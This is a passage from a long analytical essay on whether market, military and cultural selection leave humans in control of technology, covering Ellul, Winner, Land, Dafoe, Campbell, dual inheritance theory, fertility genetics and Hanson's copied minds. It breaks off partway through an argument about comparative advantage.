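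Markets therefore select for profit, and efficiency is only one source of it. A plant can also survive because its customers have no other supplier. This weakens the argument that whatever wins in the market must be technically superior, and weakens even more the argument that it must be good for people.

The strength of selection can also change. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that employment at American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity over recent decades, even though shocks to productivity had become more varied. More productive businesses still tended to grow, but by less than before. This suggests that selection depends on things people can alter, such as regulation, the costs of hiring and firing, and the market power of large firms.

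### What selection can do with one bit

Economic selection explains little of the design of a steam engine or a computer chip. Engineers supplied most of the information in these designs, and firms made many of the later improvements without losing market share to competitors. But selection can explain changes in how common a design is. It can also spread practices whose advantages nobody understands, and it gives managers a reason to copy practices they dislike.

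Loose selection leaves an employer some freedom. A company that keeps human staff at slightly higher cost may survive for decades if it has loyal customers or little competition. This is much harder if its rivals can do the same work at half the price. In Alchian's example of rising wages, the market only sorts firms by how much labour they use and does not design the machines. Where engineers have already built machines that can do the work, one bit of selection, repeated across an industry, could remove most of the workers.

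## From 1954: whether technology follows a course of its own

Market selection is often weak enough that people can refuse a profitable machine. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, thought people would stop wanting to refuse. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that modern people come to judge every method by its efficiency. As a result, technology develops by its own logic, and societies adapt to it more than they steer it. This thesis is known as autonomous technology. The English translation came out in 1964. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, the novelist Aldous Huxley had brought the book to the translator's attention.

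### Efficiency as the only test

Ellul's subject was technique, by which he meant any rationally designed method for getting the best result. Accounting, advertising and police work are techniques as much as steam engines are. He thought that once people have measured two methods, they have nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides whether four is more than three. He called a person in this position, such as a manager replacing a good method with a more efficient one, "a device for recording effects and results" and said that a machine could do the same.

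New techniques also create a need for further techniques. In eighteenth-century England, the flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. Inventors responded with spinning machines, which produced more yarn than hand weavers could use. That surplus gave other inventors a reason to build the power loom, although nobody had planned the sequence.

Human purposes change as well. Ellul thought that people take goals such as happiness and justice for granted and concentrate on finding means, until the goals no longer influence what they do. Andrew Feenberg notes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that Ellul saw this in all modern societies, whatever their political ideology. But Ellul also held that a technique advances only if it satisfies a social need, and that people make decisions at every step.

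The comparison with arithmetic leaves out a decision, because a method is efficient only relative to the inputs and results that someone has chosen to count. A battery cage is an efficient way to produce eggs if the hen's suffering is not counted. The European Union banned the barest type of cage from 2012, and egg producers then looked for the cheapest method the new rule allowed. Ellul therefore needed to explain why people would stop arguing about what to count.

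### How means reshape ends

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, offered an explanation in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. His examples include American college entrance tests, which changed what schools taught. Computers scored the tests, which could measure only what a student could show with pencil marks in four hours. Many students spent much of their final school year practising for them. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers as saying that they would not require writing if the tests did not.

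A general need can also turn into a need for particular equipment. The wish to travel becomes the wish for a car, and anyone who wants a car has to support roads and a fuel supply. Most people encounter such a system only as consumers, after its designers have decided what it is for.

The organisations that run large systems can also influence demand directly. Winner describes firms that buy up their suppliers to escape the market, and industries that dominate the agencies meant to regulate them. In the 1970s, power companies advertised luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public about an energy crisis. After landing men on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the real argument for all these proposals was that the organisation should not be allowed to fall apart.

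Human needs have always depended on what a society can make. Nobody needed a telephone in 1800, for example. Winner accepts this, and he does not call the newer needs false. He objects that organisations now create needs for their own products far more deliberately than in any earlier period, though he adds that not every large system does this.

Reverse adaptation weakens the argument that humans must be in control because they do the selecting. If a breeder's dogs could change his taste in dogs, he would have less control than he supposed. But in Winner's examples, other people change the public's taste, and they sometimes fail. He lists the American supersonic airliner among the projects that aerospace firms promoted because they needed the work, yet Congress cut off its funding in 1971. NASA got its shuttle but sent no astronauts to Mars, and its share of federal spending fell from over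 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Winner was not a fatalist, and in *The Whale and the Reactor* he asked how people could limit technology to suit the kind of world they would like to build.

### Land's prediction and Land's approval

The British philosopher Nick Land went much further. He argued that capital and machine intelligence form a single self-reinforcing process that uses humans and then dispenses with them. He presented this account in "Meltdown", a 1994 conference talk described in RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes a line he wrote that year: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In 1993 he had called capitalism an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from "enemy resources", which Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*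 takes to mean mankind.

Taken literally, this puts the effect before the cause, but a more ordinary mechanism would produce much the same result. Investors pay for machines now because they expect profits later, the machines raise profits, and the profits pay for better machines. Competition keeps the process going. 421's *Nick Land* quotes a passage in which Land describes capital as many capitals at war, so owners face the same pressure to keep up with rivals as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

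Land also thinks politics has become too slow to intervene. *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes a "brake failure", in which institutions can no longer make decisions before events overtake them. Accelerationism is the school of thought, associated with Land, whose followers expect this process to speed up and often welcome it.

The feedback between profit and machinery can explain why both grow, but not why humans would become dispensable. At present humans do most of the work, buy most of the products and own the capital. Machines would have to take over these roles, and the feedback does not guarantee that they can. The claim about brakes is also hard to reconcile with 2020, when governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of a virus, and air travel for the year fell by about two-thirds. However, those governments were responding to deaths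 that everyone could see.

Land could be right about the future but wrong to welcome it. An essay in e-flux says his vision allows the human to be discarded as "mere drag" on a planetary intelligence. Calling humans drag assumes that the growth of intelligence matters and that human survival does not. Being unstoppable would not make the process good, any more than it makes ageing good. Ellul believed something close to Land's causal claim but deplored the process. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) calls for the upward spiral of technology and capital to continue forever, but he expects it to serve people, so his enthusiasm is no evidence for Land's prediction.

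### The bicycle

Sociologists who studied how particular machines came about found little sign of a single course. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as their main example. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older people considered it dangerous, and a long skirt made it almost impossible to mount. These groups saw different problems in the machine and wanted different designs. Builders tried many variants over about two decades before the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air-filled tyres became standard.

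Air tyres also meant different things to different people. Their makers offered them as a cure for vibration, which did not bother racing cyclists. The racers laughed at the tyres until riders using them began to win, and then wanted them for speed. Pinch and Bijker concluded that a design wins only after social groups agree on what it is for, not because it is inherently the best, and that the groups could have agreed on something else.

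This is a strong objection to Ellul, who assumed that everyone applies the same test. However, the racers changed their minds because of race results, which were hard to explain away. People can also be free to choose how bicycles are designed while having very little freedom over larger developments. They could easily have ended up with different bicycles, but it is harder to imagine an industrial society that never built bicycles at all. Winner later objected that the approach focuses on groups that have a say in a design and overlooks those that don't. Hand weavers, for example, had little influence on the design of the power loom.

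### Competition between societies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that both sides could be right. Groups can choose which technologies to adopt and how to organise themselves around them. But some choices bring more wealth or military power than others. Groups that choose differently may go bankrupt, be conquered, or copy their rivals to avoid either outcome. Someone who later surveys the survivors will find that they made similar choices, and may conclude that the technology forced them to. Dafoe called this theory military–economic adaptationism.

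The theory takes Alchian's argument that competition sorts firms whatever their owners think and extends it to whole societies, so it does not depend on Ellul's psychology. In the Price equation, conquest falls under the selection term and defensive copying under the transmission term. Both reduce the number of societies without the technology, but a society that copies survives to make other choices.

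How much freedom remains depends on how harsh the competition is. Suppose 100 states refuse a new weapon, and each decade a fifth of those still refusing give in or are conquered. After a century, about 11 will still be refusing. If only a twentieth drop out each decade, about 60 will still be refusing after a century.

Dafoe's theory applies only under certain conditions, and he treats the scale of analysis as the most prominent. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years will find arguments, accidents and real choices, while one who compares all states over several centuries will find that nearly all of them ended up with firearms and railways. Economic and military competition must also be strong enough to limit the paths that societies can take. For competition to do this, the technology must make a substantial difference to wealth or power, and at least one rival must be willing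 to use it. The theory therefore explains little about details such as the shape of a bicycle.

There is some evidence for the part about competition. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They examined about two centuries of adoption and found that it was faster when power was spread among more states. Some of this relationship may run the other way, since a country that industrialises can become a power. But if Milner and Solstad are right, the pressure to adopt new technology depends on how widely power is spread, and technology is more autonomous in some periods than in others.

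### Technologies that people restrained or gave up

Ellul himself offered the ancient Greeks as a case of restraint. He thought they had deliberately rejected technique, out of self-control, and had allowed only modest techniques that met material needs. But when Dionysius of Syracuse was preparing for war with Carthage in 399 BC, he gathered craftsmen from across the Greek world, and they developed the catapult. If the Greeks did restrain themselves, they made an exception for war, as one would expect from Dafoe's theory.

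Japan is a better example. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early seventeenth century, its government restricted gun-making, and Japanese guns changed little for the next two hundred years. Noel Perrin made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), although his title exaggerates, because farmers kept guns to protect their crops and lords kept them in armouries. The restraint lasted for several generations, while there was peace at home and no serious threat from abroad. Competition with foreign powers ended it after American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

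Restraint has sometimes survived even when a rival cheated. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty against them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the same treaty but secretly expanded its programme. The United States did not suffer for its restraint, probably because germs are slow and hard to aim, and a country with nuclear weapons has little use for them. South Africa went further and dismantled six nuclear weapons around 1990, when the threats on its borders were receding and its government was preparing to end white minority rule.

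In other cases people developed a weapon but refrained from using it. Germany produced thousands of tonnes of nerve agents during the Second World War but did not use them in battle, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

Rich societies can refuse some civilian technologies without losing much. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but, after a 1978 referendum, never switched it on. Austrians had plenty of hydroelectric power and remained among the richest people in the world. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and no one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, so cloning offers no firm or army a quick advantage. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray propellants that damage the ozone layer, were far more useful. Governments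 agreed in 1987 to phase them down, and manufacturers could comply without losing business to competitors because the rules came to cover almost every country and substitutes were available.

It is hard to find a case where people permanently gave up a technology that offered their rivals a large and usable advantage. This supports Dafoe, but less than it might seem, because people usually judge the advantage in hindsight. A technology that nobody developed tends to look useless, and biological weapons might look very different after fifty more years of open competition to improve them. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to estimate the advantage before knowing whether people had given the technology up.

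### The claim that the future of AI is fixed

Many governments and companies expect AI to bring both wealth and military power, which makes it much harder to restrain than human cloning. The company Mechanize builds simulated work environments for training AI agents and aims to automate all work. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) draws the extreme conclusion that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives.

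Mechanize stands to make money if automation goes ahead. If nobody can prevent automation, it is also harder to blame the company for helping to bring it about. Both are good reasons to examine the argument carefully, but neither refutes it.

A common argument for this kind of view is that people often invent the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and people in the Americas took up farming without contact with farmers elsewhere. Such cases suggest that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will probably make the discovery. They are much weaker evidence of what a society will do with it. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but no one there is known to have built a cart, probably because there were no large animals to pull one.

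Economic incentives are also less fixed than physical constraints, because governments create some of them. If a government taxes wages more heavily than machinery, employers have a reason to automate that a later government can remove. Dafoe's theory would support Mechanize only if competition stayed intense and AI that replaces people had a large advantage over AI that assists them. Both may turn out to be true, but neither is settled.

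An essay from the Hoover Institution rejects this whole outlook, arguing that the meaning of AI will come from the uses humans design and that "we are still driving the story". That is a fair reply to Ellul, but it doesn't answer Dafoe, because even if humans design every use of AI, competition with rivals may leave them few designs to choose from.

The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make a better point, which Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies to AI. Even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has consequences. A government that is sure its rivals will never stop has no reason to propose a limit, and the rivals may take its build-up as proof that they can't stop either. Dotson (2015) argues that such beliefs also have social causes, and that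 everyday experience of technology can persuade people that it is unavoidable.

Even if full automation were certain to come eventually, it could take ten years or a hundred. The timing would determine whether it affects people now in mid-career or their great-grandchildren, and how long societies have to prepare.

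## From 1975: when culture and genes reward different behaviour

Competition between societies can spread railways and firearms, and it may also spread moral rules. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, that competition had spread such rules since the first cities. He also argued that the rules restrain selfish inclinations which natural selection keeps producing in people.

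### Why cities needed commandments

Campbell started from a problem in genetics. If a gene makes some members of a group brave in defending the others, everyone is safer, including the cowards, but only the brave risk dying before they have children. The cowards therefore leave more offspring, and the gene becomes rarer. Brave groups might still replace cowardly ones, but Campbell concluded from the geneticists' models that this would outweigh the gene's losses within groups only under special and unlikely conditions.

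Ants avoid the problem because their soldiers are sterile. A soldier that runs away has no more offspring than one that fights, and brave soldiers help their mother, the queen, have more. Humans, by contrast, all compete to have children. Yet people in ancient Egypt, China, Mexico and Peru built cities with full-time specialists and stored food, and urban societies have since produced celibate priests and suicide pilots. Campbell concluded that social evolution had made cities possible, and that it had to counter the selfish tendencies that biological evolution continued to favour.

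He pointed out that the religions of these civilisations condemned much the same failings, including greed, dishonesty, cowardice and lust. Ants would not need such commandments. In his account, groups with better rules conquered or converted their neighbours, or the neighbours copied the rules. Nobody had to understand why a rule worked, and useless rules survived along with useful ones.

Campbell called all this speculation and admitted that he had failed to convince several specialists. A rule can also last because it suits the rulers who teach it, whether or not it helps the group. Culture and genes do not have to stay opposed, either. Campbell reported the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that punishing cheats can leave them with fewer children. A society that hangs or banishes its most violent members selects against any genes that contributed to their violence.

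Campbell doubted that competition still improved the rules of modern nations. There are few of them, and each is such a large part of the others' surroundings that a change in one alters conditions for the rest. Such nations can push one another further in the same direction, with nothing to stop them. He also thought modern weapons had made military patriotism obsolete, although it had once helped groups survive.

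Campbell's remarks on technology bear most directly on human dominance. Craftsmen once preserved their knowledge through long apprenticeships and pressure to conform. Since the invention of printing and the industrial revolution, books and machines have held much of that knowledge, so people can experiment more freely without losing it. Campbell saw no similar substitute for the upbringing and social pressure that preserve moral rules. If he was right, technology could go on accumulating while the rules that keep large societies together decayed.

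### How a habit can spread while its carriers have fewer children

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a belief or a way of building an arch. Memes spread because people remember and repeat them, whether or not the memes help anyone have children. A priest, for example, can pass on the ideal of celibacy to boys who are not his sons, whereas a gene for celibacy would soon disappear. The comparison with genes is loose, because nobody has found a unit of culture as definite as a gene.

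Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson did not use such a unit in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They used equations to track how common a habit or belief becomes. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* traces this method to population genetics and to the first models of cultural transmission in 1973. Boyd and Richerson's approach is called dual inheritance theory because people inherit genes from two parents and culture from parents, teachers, friends and strangers.

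Boyd and Richerson described several ways culture changes. People improve a technique by trial and error and teach the result. They compare the alternatives they know and keep the one that seems to work best. Often they cannot tell which is best, so they do what most people do or copy whoever is successful. A boy who imitates a great hunter may copy his prayers and haircut along with his way of setting traps. Some habits also become common because the people who have them are more likely to survive, or to reach positions where others learn from them.

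Imitation can therefore spread harmful habits, but natural selection could still favour the genes that make people good at it. A child who copies adults avoids years of dangerous mistakes, and people can adapt to a new environment much faster by learning than their descendants could by genetic change. Selection favours imitation as long as these benefits exceed the average harm from the bad habits.

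The central result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that people without a certain habit, such as postponing a family to become a teacher, leave one child each on average, while people with it (carriers) leave 0.8. All the carriers' children adopt the habit, and each carrier also passes it to an average of *e* other people's children. While the habit is rare, the number of carriers multiplies by 0.8 + *e* in each generation, and the rest of the population stays almost the same size. The habit therefore spreads if *e* is greater than 0.2.

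Extra adopters become harder to find as the habit spreads, because more children already have it. Let p be the share of people with the habit, and suppose that each carrier now wins only e(1 − p) extra adopters. The share in the next generation is

p′ = [0.8p + e p(1 − p)] / (1 − 0.2p)

where the denominator is the average number of children per adult. Whenever e is above 0.2, p′ is larger than p, however common the habit already is, so in the end everyone has it. With 0.3 extra adopters per carrier, the habit takes about 25 generations to rise from 1% of the population to 10%. With one extra adopter per carrier, it takes four. Once everyone has the habit, each generation is a fifth smaller than the last, and after ten generations only 11% of the population remains.

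The threshold depends on how well parents pass on the habit. If a tenth of the carriers' children reject it, each carrier needs more than 0.28 extra adopters. If children learn only from their parents, there are no extra adopters and the habit dies out, so culture and genes reward the same behaviour. Schools, printing and broadcasting give people more chances to influence other people's children.

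Genes can also change in response. Suppose that 1% of people have genes that make them immune to the habit, and everyone else has it. For every child that immune people have, others have 0.8, so immune people have an advantage of 25% per generation. If their children always inherit the immunity, their descendants will make up half the population after about 21 generations, or nearly 600 years. A habit that spreads through schools could become widespread long before that, but it might not last.

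Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson believed that genes would always keep culture "on a leash", as Waring and Wood recount, whereas Boyd and Richerson's models contain no such final limit. Early prehistory fits the idea of a leash, because stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, perhaps because their makers' brains could not support faster learning. But culture has changed genes too. *Darwin in Mind* reports that populations with starchy diets have, on average, more copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva. Such cases do not fit the idea of a leash, because people changed their diet first and their genes changed afterwards.

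### Whether successful people have fewer children

The most important case in which culture and genes may reward different behaviour is the demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates that began in Europe and has since reached most of the world. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, note that wealth was associated with having more children before the transition and is associated with having fewer today, at least among women.

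Daniel Vining, an American demographer, argued in 1986 that the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection, was that more successful people in modern societies tended to have fewer children. If selection had shaped people to turn status and resources into descendants, they should have had more. Daniel Pérusse offered a partial answer in 1993. He surveyed men in Quebec and found that those of higher status had more sexual opportunities, which would probably have given them more children without contraception. On this view, the old motives still operate, but contraception has cut their connection to reproduction.

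Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, looked directly for genetic change, which surveys of income and family size cannot show. They used a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical associations between many genetic variants and years of schooling. They estimated these associations from about 279,000 people outside Iceland, calculated the score for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, and looked up the Icelanders' children in a national genealogy.

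Women who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and had their first child about seven months later. For men, the differences were 0.054 children, against an average of 2.73, and about five months. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the score no longer predicted how many children a woman had.

These figures give the selection term of the Price equation. Dividing 0.084 by 2.84 gives 0.030. A mother supplies half of a child's genes, so halving this gives a fall in the average score of 0.015 standard deviations per generation. The same calculation for fathers gives 0.010. After adjusting for high scorers having children later, Kong and colleagues estimated a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. That is fast for evolution, but at that rate the average would take a thousand years to fall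 by one standard deviation.

The score also explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling among Icelanders, so it poorly predicts any one person's schooling. Kong and colleagues calculated that its decline would lower average IQ by 0.04 points per decade, or by 0.3 points if the variants they had missed behave in the same way. Average test scores rose about ten times as fast as the larger estimate between 1932 and 1978, a rise that many researchers attribute to changes in society and technology. The score's decline gives some support to Wallace's idea that selection had moved from the body to the mind, but selection is not acting in the direction he expected, and its effect is tiny compared with what changes in people's surroundings can do.

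The score also doesn't isolate the effect of a person's own genes. Parents with many of these variants pass some of them on, and they may also provide a home with more books and more money. *The nature of nurture* (2018), by some of the same researchers, found that variants parents carried but did not pass on still predicted their children's schooling, with about 30% of the effect of the variants they did pass on. Differences in ancestry can also mislead if people in one region have both larger families and slightly different genes. The Icelandic study adjusted for ancestry, but its main results compare people from different families. Comparing siblings would be better, because they share a home and chance decides which of their parents' variants each inherits.

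Schooling itself explains only part of the result. Among women with the same amount of education, each standard deviation increase in the score was still associated with 0.071 fewer children. Among men with the same score, each extra year of schooling was associated with very slightly more children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that education was associated with fewer children for women and more for men, and cites similar results from the Nordic countries. Education is therefore linked to fewer children mainly among women, which suggests that the link depends on how a society combines motherhood with study and work. The claim that modern economies reward people for having fewer children is too simple to account for this difference.

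### Whether natural selection will raise fertility again

If genes affect how many children people want or manage to have, low fertility may eventually correct itself. Collins and Page built this possibility into a population forecast. The United Nations model they started from assumes that, after the demographic transition, a country's fertility varies around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

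change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the families that the children come from, and h² is the heritability of fertility, the share of the variation in fertility between people that genetic differences account for. If three couples have one, two and three children, f is 2. But half of the six children come from the family of three, so θ is 2.33. If children partly inherit their parents' fertility, the next generation will have larger families.

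Collins and Page set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the range that most twin and family studies report. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently at a constant rate. In that distribution, θ is one more than f, so their equation adds 0.3 children per woman in every generation, however high fertility already is. By 2100, it gives 2.46 children per woman in Europe and a world population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.83 and 11.3 billion in the United Nations model.

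Nothing in this equation can make fertility fall. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life could hold it down, and mention automation and virtual reality as possible causes. Under their forecast, the fertility rate in the United States should have risen by about 0.1 in the decade after 2015, but it fell from about 1.8 to about 1.6. Ten years is less than half a generation, so this doesn't refute the idea that selection is pushing fertility upwards, but it does show that other influences can easily be stronger.

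A group whose members have many children may still not grow if too many of those children leave it. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) imagine a population in which some women have 1.2 daughters on average and others have 0.33. Of the daughters, 80% in the high-fertility group and 75% in the low-fertility group become the same type as their mothers. Family size therefore runs in families, yet the population shrinks. Each high-fertility woman leaves only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 high-fertility daughters, and too few daughters of low-fertility women switch type to make up the loss.

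This is Boyd and Richerson's calculation from the point of view of a group that loses members, and there is evidence that such losses occur. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, although religious women had more children than others. Among both religious and non-religious women, those born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children than those born in the 1940s. In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups that the researchers defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement.

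A small group that keeps its birth rate high and its children in the group could still grow until it dominated the population. The Amish in North America have done both for generations, partly by limiting their members' schooling and contact with outsiders. In the terms of the earlier calculation, they keep other people's e low. These customs may contribute as much to their growth as any gene does.

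### Whether culture is replacing genes

Waring and Wood make the boldest claim about where this leads. They argue that humans are going through two connected changes: culture is replacing genes as the main form of inheritance, and organised groups are replacing individuals as the main units that adapt. They compare this to a major evolutionary transition, such as the one in which single cells came to reproduce as a body.

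They point to the speed of cultural change and also argue that culture divides people into groups more sharply than genes do. Migrants and their children mix the genes of neighbouring peoples, but newcomers often adopt the local language and customs, so the groups can remain culturally distinct. Selection between groups, which Campbell thought too weak to spread genes for altruism, could therefore act strongly on customs.

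*Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* uses a mathematical model to develop the argument, and BioScience published the theory in 2025. ScienceAlert reports that the researchers think the transition may already be under way and speeding up. Waring asks people whether their genes or the country they live in matters more to how their lives turn out.

That question is persuasive about welfare but has little bearing on inheritance, because a country's hospitals can add decades to everyone's life without affecting which of its citizens have more children. A better test is how much of the difference in survival and reproduction comes from culture, and some of the evidence on that points to a larger role for genes. Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins in which genes explained almost none of the variation in women's fertility before the demographic transition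 and as much as 40% to 50% during it. Inherited differences between women apparently mattered more once custom no longer determined family size.

Other researchers doubt that human groups are stable enough for a major transition. Waring and Wood quote Eörs Szathmáry, one of the biologists who developed the idea, as saying that human groups are "too transitory" for a purely biological transition. People move, marry into other groups and belong to several groups at once, while a liver cell cannot move to another body. Waring and Wood reply that the transition is cultural and does not need genetically separate groups. But people can also change their nationality, employer and religion, so a cultural group has to keep persuading or forcing its members to stay.

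*The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* questions whether culture is the right explanation. Some ants and termites grow fungus for food and live in large societies with a division of labour, as humans did after they took up grain farming. If insects developed a similar arrangement without human culture, the economics of producing and storing food may explain more of it than the way people learn does.

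### Whether people lose when genes do

Genes can lose influence over behaviour without harming people. A woman who has one child and the career she wanted may be entirely satisfied even though her genes become rarer, because people don't have to care how many copies of their genes exist. Dawkins ended his original discussion of memes by arguing that people can rebel against both their genes and their memes, and contraception is clearly a successful rebellion against genes.

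Waring and Wood list the loss of full individual autonomy and of control over reproduction among the usual marks of a major transition. If their theory is correct, groups of humans could dominate the Earth while most of their members had little say in what the groups did. Humans would then remain dominant as a species, but most people would have lost their share of that dominance.

A habit could also shrink the human population if it spreads while the people who have it have too few children to replace themselves. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, and at that rate each generation would be roughly a third the size of the one before. But a much smaller population could still control the planet, as people did when there were one billion of them. And as long as a habit exists only in human minds, it cannot outlast the people who have it, and if their numbers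 dwindle, those who rejected the habit will inherit what they leave.

That protection weakens as people build more of their know-how into machines, which Campbell noticed they had begun to do. Unlike a library, which is useless without readers, an automated factory can keep producing with very few workers. An economy that lowers the birth rate would then not have to shrink with its population. An ageing society also has a strong reason to build such factories. Europe had about 3.5 people of working age for each person over 65 in 2015, and Collins and Page expect only 2.0 by 2100, even with the fertility recovery they predict.

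## From 1982: machines as cheaper competitors for human work and resources

If automated factories can produce goods with hardly any workers, machines may one day do without the people who built them. Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, proposed a precedent from the origin of life. In *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982), he argued that a hereditary material older than DNA supported the development of its successor, which then replaced it. He called this a genetic takeover.

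### From clay to DNA, and from DNA to machines

Cairns-Smith thought the first hereditary material was clay. Clay crystals grow in layers, and he proposed that each layer could copy irregularities in the layer below. When a crystal broke, the pieces would carry the pattern and keep growing. Crystals with some patterns would grow faster or stick better to a stream bed, and so leave more pieces. Clay would then meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

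Organic molecules began as aids to the clay. For example, a crystal would spread if its surface helped form molecules that held it together. Some of these molecules eventually came to carry hereditary information themselves. Once they could also run their own chemistry, lineages that stopped using clay did better. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to scaffolding, which builders remove once a stone arch can stand.

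The evidence for clay is weak. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and his colleagues broke crystals of an organic salt and grew new crystals from the pieces. The new crystals copied the old irregularities but added so many new ones that the pattern would soon have disappeared. But a takeover could happen with other materials. It requires only that the old material benefits from the new one until the new one no longer depends on it.

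Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to humans in *Mind Children* (1988). He pointed out that humans rely on a growing culture stored outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still needs living people, but machines do more each year to maintain it. He predicted that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one machine generation to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He regarded the machines as humanity's children and did not think their succession was a reason for despair.

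This condition is demanding, because a robot industry that could do everything except make computer chips would still need people. A takeover also need not eliminate the old material, since the Earth still has plenty of clay. But unlike clay, people need food, land and energy to survive, and machines or their owners may want these for something else. Human survival would then depend partly on what people could still afford.

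### Copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen to wages if people could copy minds. He imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before they learn to design human-level intelligence from scratch. He called such a model an upload, and later an em, short for emulation. An upload has the skills and memories of the person scanned, so a copy can start work at once, without upbringing or training.

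In Hanson's example, contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, but one uploaded lawyer would consider a copy's life worth living at $4 an hour, including the cost of its hardware. A lender pays for a copy, which repays the loan from its wages. More copies are worth making until competition among them pushes the wage down to about $4. This happens even if every other lawyer would refuse to work for so little, and most contract lawyers may end up as copies of one person. To keep wages higher, the uploads willing to copy themselves would have to agree to limit their numbers, or a government would have to restrict copying.

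Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage in each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get a second productive em to compete. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and training a lawyer costs $1 million. If 10,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds only one cent to the hourly cost.

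Copying would also expose human values to rapid natural selection. Yudkowsky had argued that companies copy themselves too inaccurately for selection to accumulate improvements, but an upload's copy begins with the same skills and values as the original. Uploads who refused to make copies would become a smaller share of the population. Those who made copies just because they liked having them would multiply at first but lose out when their money ran short. Hanson expected the most successful lineages to be those whose values brought the greatest long-term return on investment, including investment in new copies. Their members would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive and would not be much troubled by ending an unprofitable copy.

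Ordinary people's wages would fall too, but Hanson did not think they had to become poor. Total wealth would grow, so people with a broad range of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. He advised people who did not want to be copied many times to expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". A summary of his book *The Age of Em* (2016) similarly describes humans as living comfortably on the margins of em (upload) society. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson largely agreed that humans would consume far more than they needed to survive, while much more numerous machines would earn only enough to keep running.

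Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) to other parts of the book. He thought employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If so, Hanson could not infer how ems would live from how ordinary people behave. This weakens Hanson's description of em society but strengthens his prediction about wages, because such people would accept lower pay.

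Hanson's assumption that uploaded human minds would come first looks doubtful, because nobody has uploaded one, while engineers have made AI much more capable by training it on data. But his argument about wages applies to any worker that firms can copy cheaply and legally, including an AI program.

### When comparative advantage protects wages

Suppose a person makes 10 units of a product an hour and a machine makes 100. If machine time is plentiful at $5 an hour, each unit costs 5 cents to make by machine, so a person can earn at most $0.50 an hour. If machine time is scarce and rents at $500, each unit costs $5, and the same person can earn $50. The general rule is

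highest wage = (person's output ÷ machine's output) × machine rent

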